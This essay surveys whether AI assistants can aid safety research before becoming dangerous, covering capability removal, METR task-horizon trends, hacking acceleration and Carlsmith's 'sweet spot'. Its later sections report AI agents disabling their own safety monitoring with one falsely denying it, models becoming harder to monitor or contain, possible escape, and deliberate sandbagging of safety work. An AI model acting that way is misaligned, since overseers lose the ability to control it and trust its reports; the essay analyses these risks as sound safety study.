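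Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the combined task and the four simple ones, and 27 learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. Each simple task depends on four of 64 positions, which can be chosen in 635,376 ways, while the combined task depends on 16, which can be chosen in about 489 trillion ways. This difference may help explain why the combined task is so hard to learn directly, although a network does not try the choices one by one. A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine their four answers.

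A system may likewise be unable to learn some scientific skills by training on them alone. But every simple task in this experiment was a component of the difficult one, so the result supports teaching arithmetic before algebra much more strongly than it supports teaching history to a system that will do physics. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

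They then tried to extract one skill from a network that had learned two unrelated combined tasks. They deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first task with a little training. Often they could restore some of the second task too, because the same neurons had served both. The overlap varied even between networks that differed only in their random starting point. In these small networks, extra training that pushed whole neurons towards zero removed the second task for good.

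For real language models, they chose predicting Python code as the skill to keep. They pruned a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and found that it needed less data to reach a given accuracy than a network of the same size trained from scratch or by distillation. However, after a little more training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. Knowledge of Python was apparently spread through the whole network, so there was no separate section to keep.

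Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so it is unknown how much general, scientific or dangerous ability the models lost. A developer who prunes a model to make it safe would have to check that the unwanted skills were gone, since the toy networks often kept some of their unwanted skills after pruning.

### Designs that start narrow

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and keep it from learning about people. It should be hard for a system that knows very little about people to deceive or manipulate them, even if it is very good at chemistry.

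The proposal addresses a different danger from the filters above, because a model brilliant at chemistry would still be useful to someone designing a weapon. If developers applied it strictly, it would also remove scientists' written judgements, which a model might need to learn research taste. Safety research would suffer in particular, because a model without information about what people believe or want could hardly help decide what honesty requires. Today's science-specialised language models don't test the proposal, because most began as general models.

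Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would restrict the objective more than the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out their design for a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One proposes theories that could explain a set of observations, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, so its answers can reflect uncertainty when several theories fit. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals of its own and very limited means to act. They accept that agent-like behaviour could still arise in unexpected ways.

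Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The paper argues for a design and does not report discoveries by a working system.

Research requires action as well as explanation. Telling gravity from a spring-like force, for example, can take a new experiment, however well the old observations are explained. Scientist AI could still help by estimating how much each possible experiment would reduce the uncertainty, and people would then choose one and run it. This would work well in a laboratory where each experiment takes a week.

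Having a person approve each step would be impractical for research like that of Kosmos, which consists of thousands of small steps. A developer could write a program that automatically runs whichever experiment Scientist AI ranks highest and gives it the result. But the combined system would then choose actions for their consequences, which the design was meant to avoid. It might still be safer than an ordinary agent if the program ran only experiments from a list of harmless ones, such as simulations, but its safety would depend heavily on what the list included.

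### Limits on use

Companies can also leave a model's knowledge intact and limit what it does for users. They can withhold tools such as internet access, train the model to refuse certain requests, or have a separate program, called a classifier, spot those requests and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic uses a classifier this way with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic, blocked requests about biology and chemistry may go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques to Claude Opus 4.8.

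These limits can hinder a scientist more than any of the filters above. Anthropic has acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Opus 5. It planned to give vetted biologists access to the stronger model.

The most controversial limit was on AI research itself. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the system card, in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic wrote that because recent models could speed up their own development, it would make Fable 5 less effective at tasks such as building the infrastructure for training large models or designing AI chips, and would not tell users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included changing the user's prompt before the model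 received it.

Fortune (2026) reports that a backlash began within hours. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon apologised and made the limit visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

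One complaint is that such limits also hamper safety research. Safety researchers train models, modify them and run experiments on many processors, so their requests can look like those of a rival company. Anthropic describes the restricted tasks as a narrow set, mainly concerning large-scale infrastructure and chips, and most safety experiments need neither. But it also says its blocking safeguards are intentionally broad, so some mistakes are likely. How often they block safety work is unclear.

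The hidden version would have caused a worse problem than refusal, because a researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that an idea doesn't work or that the model is less capable than it is. If the switch to a weaker model is visible, the researcher at least knows to discard the result or ask for access.

### Does the ability to discover survive?

None of the experiments with filtering, unlearning, compartments or pruning tested whether the altered model could discover anything. They measured how well it predicted text or answered questions with known answers, and most of the models were far too small to do research. The closest result is that filtered protein models still predicted the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, which is useful to biologists but is prediction within an existing framework.

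Limits on use have more evidence behind them, because they don't change the model's answers to the requests they allow. Claude Fable found its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about six weeks after Anthropic introduced the limits, none of which covered algebra. As an employee, Alpöge may not have been using the public version, but a question about polynomials should not have triggered that version's classifiers. But the dangerous knowledge remains in the model, so safety depends on the classifiers working and on nobody stealing a copy of the model.

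GRAM could provide a better test of the other methods. Researchers could give the same model an open problem in biology many times, with its virology compartment switched on in half the attempts and off in the rest, and compare the results. They could do the same with compartments for history or law. This would show how much those subjects contribute to scientific discovery, without the expense of training a separate model for each.

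## How long the window between useful and dangerous assistants might last

Nobody has yet shown that a developer can remove a broad model's dangerous abilities and keep its ability to make discoveries. Until someone does, safety researchers will have to work in the window between when AI assistants become substantially useful for research and when equally available assistants become dangerous. There will be a window only if the models become useful first, and its length depends on which dangers matter and how fast the models improve.

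### Dangers that come with research ability

Hacking is the dangerous ability most closely tied to research, because it draws on the same skill as programming. To fix a bug, a programmer reads someone else's code, works out what it does under unusual conditions, and runs it to check. A hacker does the same but exploits the fault instead of repairing it. A model that learns to debug software well therefore learns much of what a hacker needs. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the announcement, engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that let an outsider run code on someone else's computer, and by morning they had a complete, working program that exploited one.

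In biology and chemistry, even a very narrow tool can be dangerous. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous, so that chemists can discard them, would also be useful to a poisoner. Its training data, objective and output may all be as narrow as AlphaFold's, but the harm comes from the subject and the user's purpose. The user still has to make the substance, which takes skill and equipment. A general-purpose model may be worse at designing the substance but better at helping with the rest of the work.

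Narrowness and safety are therefore separate questions. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, has a little knowledge of almost everything but could probably do very little harm.

To escape human control, an AI system has to pursue a goal itself, which a design tool does not do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, notes that some AI systems could not disempower humanity because they are not agents of the relevant kind. A protein-design tool might become dangerous when used by a malicious person without ever becoming dangerous by itself. Both dangers apply to a research agent that writes code and plans for days, and they may arise at different times.

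### A simple model

Suppose an assistant becomes useful when it can do tasks that take a human expert h1 hours, and dangerous when it can do tasks that take h2 hours. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every T months, then:

```
window = T × log2(h2 / h1)
```

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. If assistants become useful at 40 hours (a working week) and dangerous at 320 hours (about two months of work), the ratio is eight, or three doublings. At four months per doubling, the window is 12 months.

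Progress may also speed up as AI does more of the research. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the window is 4 + 3.2 + 2.56, or about 9.8 months. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, perhaps because experiments become more expensive, the window is about 14.6 months.

Acceleration matters more when the two levels are far apart. The table gives the window in months when the first doubling takes four.

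| h2/h1 | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 20% less than the last | Each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 9.8 | 7 |
| 64 | 24 | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | 40 | 17.9 | 8.0 |

If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the total can never exceed 20 months, however large the ratio. A safety measure that keeps a model harmless up to a much higher level of ability extends the window by years if progress is steady, but perhaps by only weeks if each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

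Nobody knows h1 or h2, so the ratio of eight is only an illustration. Researchers have measured T, but only for certain kinds of work.

### The task-length trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took.

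A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can work alone. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about every 4.3 months. A ratio of eight is three doublings, which gives a window of 12.9 months. Since 2019, when the record begins, the doubling time was 197 days, which gives 19.4 months. METR's earlier set of tasks had produced a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so changing the tasks alone shortened the calculated window by more than three months.

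By May 2026 the newer tasks were also too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that the doubling time in the original plot was four months and that, according to the update, some abilities are still improving exponentially. Four months is therefore a reasonable value of T for tasks that a computer can check.

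Some evidence suggests that T has been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The change from 2024 to 2025 implies that each doubling took roughly 15% less time than the one before, not far from the 20% in the example. But these figures come from METR's older tasks. On METR's newer tasks, the doubling time already averaged 131 days since 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration may reflect the choice of tasks.

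Two reanalyses test other parts of the model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, each doubling adds about the same difficulty. That regularity is reassuring for the model because assistants that help substantially with research are well past the 30-minute mark, but it doesn't show that the pattern holds for tasks lasting months.

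ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. An error that affects h1 and h2 equally doesn't change the window's length, but it does change when the window opens. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months when T is four months.

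A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For 1 September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes for real work. Matching the same models more closely reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times. The smaller gap is still about five doublings, or 20 months.

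Naam's extrapolation estimates task length from an index of benchmark scores rather than from METR's direct measurements. He acknowledges critics who say that this index may not be the best measure and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of the other two. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that it defines a task's length by how long a new hire would take, not an experienced employee. So the size of the gap is uncertain, though there is little doubt that it exists.

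A constant gap would delay the thresholds for usefulness and danger equally if both depended on real work. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If usefulness depends on real research and danger depends on skills closer to the benchmark, the window gets shorter.

### Why danger could come first

The formula assumes that one ability determines both usefulness and danger. If they depend on different abilities, each has its own starting point and speed. Let a1 be the length of research task that models can do now and a2 the length of hacking task, with doubling times T1 and T2:

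```
months until useful    = T1 × log2(h1 / a1)
months until dangerous = T2 × log2(h2 / a2)
```

Suppose models can now do one-hour research tasks and become useful at 32 hours. At six months per doubling, that takes 30 months. Suppose they can also do 16-hour hacking tasks and become dangerous at 128 hours. At four months per doubling, that takes 12 months, so they become dangerous 18 months before they become useful. If danger instead required ten doublings, it would take 40 months, and models would be useful for ten months before becoming dangerous. The danger threshold is higher in both cases, so comparing the thresholds h1 and h2 alone doesn't show whether models become useful or dangerous first.

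The two kinds of ability seem to be developing at different speeds. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. An exploit either gets into the test system or fails, but deciding whether safety researchers have asked the right question takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. They also did badly at designing new AI tests. Both tasks are closer to the difficult parts of safety research than debugging is.

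Safety work also includes easier problems. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help people coordinate before it can help with alignment research, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Securing software is another example, because a model that finds flaws can help defenders fix them. Each kind of help has its own window, and some may already be open while others may never open.

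### What has sped up so far

Another way to compare abilities is by the rate of discovery in different fields. In August 2026, METR plotted all the public records it could find and looked for a change around January 2026. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) had sped up sharply. Discovery in mathematics had probably sped up too, though this was harder to measure, and there was no clear sign of a speedup in optimisation.

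The clearest evidence came from individual software projects and companies:

| | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Much of the increase in vulnerabilities found in cURL and OpenSSL is credited to AI. Only 11% of the Firefox vulnerabilities and 1.3% of Microsoft's are, although discoverers don't always say how they found a flaw. The AI discoveries in cURL were also less serious on average. Twelve of the 15 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

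A large increase in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, one component of hacking, has so far not produced an equally large increase in harm. *How much has discovery accelerated?* cites the security firm VulnCheck, which found that the number of known vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited rose by only 10%. The gap may reflect a delay, since attackers sometimes use a flaw months or years after its disclosure. But by mid-November the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, and the exploited share was still near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

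METR counted three mathematics problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, that people had solved with AI by August. It called this weak evidence of acceleration. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month also nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. The many AI results in the following months are stronger evidence that mathematics has accelerated.

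METR examined seven long-running series of optimisation results, including the training speed records for small neural networks. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. METR finds it puzzling that progress has not accelerated, given how many successes AI companies have announced.

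METR's possible explanations have different implications for the window. Companies may be paying for far more searches for vulnerabilities than for better chess programs. Some fields may also be harder for AI than others, in which case hacking-related skills may have arrived before the skills needed to improve AI systems. Or AI companies may be keeping better training methods secret, which they have good reasons to do. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled supports this last explanation for AI research, but secrecy can't explain the slow progress of Stockfish, whose code is public.

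### From restricted to freely available

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model and promised up to $100 million of free use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

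On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, for general use. That left little time to repair the world's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that, by VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Finding the flaws was fast, but maintainers still had to understand each report, write a repair and persuade users to install it.

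Safeguards on a company's servers do not protect a model that anyone can download. Such open-weight models are cheap to retrain, and users can leave out any separate program that blocks dangerous requests. The lag between closed and open models therefore limits how long a company's restrictions can delay wider access to an ability. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

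These different lags could slightly lengthen the window for people who rely on open-weight models. Suppose closed models become useful in month 0 and dangerous in month 12. If the lags stay the same, open-weight models become useful in month 3 and dangerous in month 18 or 19, so the window lasts 15 or 16 months instead of 12. This is a rough estimate because the two lags come from different tests.

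By the same arithmetic, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability in October or November 2026. Catching up might take longer because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend. If the estimate is roughly right, restricting a model to trusted users gives defenders months rather than years to prepare.

### Is there a level that is useful but safe?

Carlsmith calls the use of AI labour to make AI safer "AI for AI safety". It includes automating alignment research, securing computer systems, detecting manipulation, preparing for biological attacks and helping governments enforce agreements. He wants this because he expects AI to speed up its own development. If capabilities research can use vast amounts of AI labour while safety research depends on people, safety research will fall behind unless companies slow down.

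Carlsmith defines the "sweet spot" as the level of ability at which AI systems can radically improve society's ability to deal with the alignment problem, but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions in place. Better precautions, which raise h2 in the simple model, widen the sweet spot. Beyond it is what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them to choose not to.

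Carlsmith isn't sure the sweet spot exists. Systems may become able to take over before they are useful enough, or progress may be so fast that the period is too short to matter. People may also fail to get good safety work out of systems that could do it, perhaps because the systems deliberately do it badly or because nobody can tell good work from bad.

If there is a window in which assistants are useful but not yet dangerous, it is a good time to slow down. A six-month pause then would give safety researchers six months with more powerful assistants than an earlier pause would. But Carlsmith also warns that companies that race ahead while promising to pause at the last moment may not pause, and that an earlier pause could give governments and companies practice at coordinating.

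Some people argue that the window does not exist because alignment is too deep a problem for a weak system to solve. A system that could solve it would have to understand how AI systems acquire aims, how those aims conflict, and what a system does when its instructions are ambiguous. It could apply the same understanding to itself and notice that its own aims differed from what people wanted. It would also be a brilliant AI researcher, able to resist its developers or build a successor with its own aims. On this view, any system capable enough to be useful would already be capable enough to be dangerous.

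Some conclude that people must make the decisive progress first. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, held this view at least in early 2024. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence before trying to align superintelligent systems. Carlsmith also quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who see "an ordering error" in plans to use AI for alignment because people would already need to have aligned that AI.

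Defenders of a sweet spot reply that the first systems to take over safety research would need to be only slightly better than the best human experts and to pursue the intended aims reliably, including on open-ended work that is hard to check. They would not need to solve alignment for a superintelligence, and could then work on their successors. Weaker systems could greatly increase the labour available for making that first handover safe. Carlsmith associates a similar strategy, using AI labour while people can still control it, with the researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, though he isn't sure they would accept his description.

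Part of the disagreement is therefore about what safety work has to achieve. The critics usually have in mind a system that would still pursue human values after becoming vastly more capable and thinking those values through. The defenders want a system that doesn't deceive its developers and keeps trying to do the job they gave it. The second goal is much easier, so each side can be right about how much ability its own goal requires.

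Critics and defenders also disagree about whether capable systems will have bad aims. Critics assume they will, because developers who could already make an AI with good aims would not need an AI to solve alignment. Defenders think careful training might prevent deliberate deception in systems about as capable as the best human experts, and that deception might not arise at that level even without such training. Partial progress is worth little if bad aims are the default and a small fault is as dangerous as a large one, but if developers can gradually make systems more trustworthy, each generation can help align the next.

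The critics' argument is strongest against handing over all safety research at once. Both sides agree that if the systems in charge had seriously bad aims, people could not correct the mistake afterwards. The argument is weaker against smaller kinds of help, such as running a well-defined experiment on a detector of deceptive answers, which a system can do without understanding its own aims in any depth.

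The length of the window also depends on how much of safety research needs conceptual breakthroughs. For that work, h1 would be much higher, because AI has done worse at forming new concepts than at any other part of research.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay by a Harvard faculty member, rejects the plan for another reason. It predicts no clear gap between the arrival of an expert AI scientist and the deployment of powerful agents throughout the economy, because abilities will improve unevenly and companies will adopt them gradually. Events since then largely fit this prediction, as agents now do much commercial work but still struggle with open-ended research. The essay also expresses doubt that one brilliant idea would be enough, since society needs systems in place to use it. For example, people knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of checking whether data has changed,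 in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Its alternative is to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety at every stage. This is sensible because nobody will be sure when the window opens, but the work still has to produce results before a system becomes dangerous.

### How far automated research could shorten it

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives the best available estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster by the same factor, a 12-month window shrinks to six months, with a range of four to nine.

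Several people had expected a smaller effect. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the METR report, estimated at least 1.5. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating a short trend that far is risky, especially when the forecast includes the judgement-heavy work that models do worst.

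The public may not see the acceleration as it happens. Mowshowitz notes that one can still argue that released models show a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The case for continued acceleration depends on models Anthropic has used internally. Safety researchers outside the company could therefore have less time than released models suggest, while working with weaker assistants than Anthropic's staff have.

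A single doubling of speed halves the window, but a feedback loop that keeps getting faster would shorten it further. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. After reading the report, he expected full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but was only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

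He changed his mind mostly about the first step, because a moderate improvement in models had greatly increased useful labour. On the second, the doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the view of economists who had expected a shortage of computing power to prevent much acceleration, though a shortage could still come later. Some new methods may also appear only when developers train larger models, and extra labour cannot replace that training. On the third, some recent progress came because new methods such as reinforcement learning were easy to improve, which may not last. Progress could still follow the columns of the earlier table in which each doubling is faster than the last, but the evidence so far better supports a one-off speed-up.

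How much safety work fits in the window depends on its length and on how much AI speeds up safety research. If capabilities progress and safety research both double in speed, a 12-month window shrinks to six months but still fits as much safety work as before. If safety research speeds up by only 20%, those six months fit what would previously have taken 7.2 months. Carlsmith describes this as a race between two feedback loops, one improving capabilities and the other improving safety. METR has measured something close to the first, but no comparable measurement exists for the second.

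### The strongest models in late 2026

By November 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their newest systems were already dangerous. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The companies had struggled to contain or control some of these models in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

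These are reports of employees' opinions, and outsiders cannot inspect the models, but public evidence shows that oversight is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out reasoning that people can read, and that other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace reading it. OpenAI researchers (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that the ability to solve problems without written reasoning closely follows improvements in pre-training. If so, the improvements that make assistants more useful also make them harder to oversee, which lowers h2 towards h1.

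ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI has also described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Even the harmless explanation is a problem for using such agents in safety research, because researchers have to report their experiments accurately.

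Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would delay misuse by outsiders, but it would also keep the best research assistants away from most safety researchers. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A system could escape control from inside the company while helping to build its successor.
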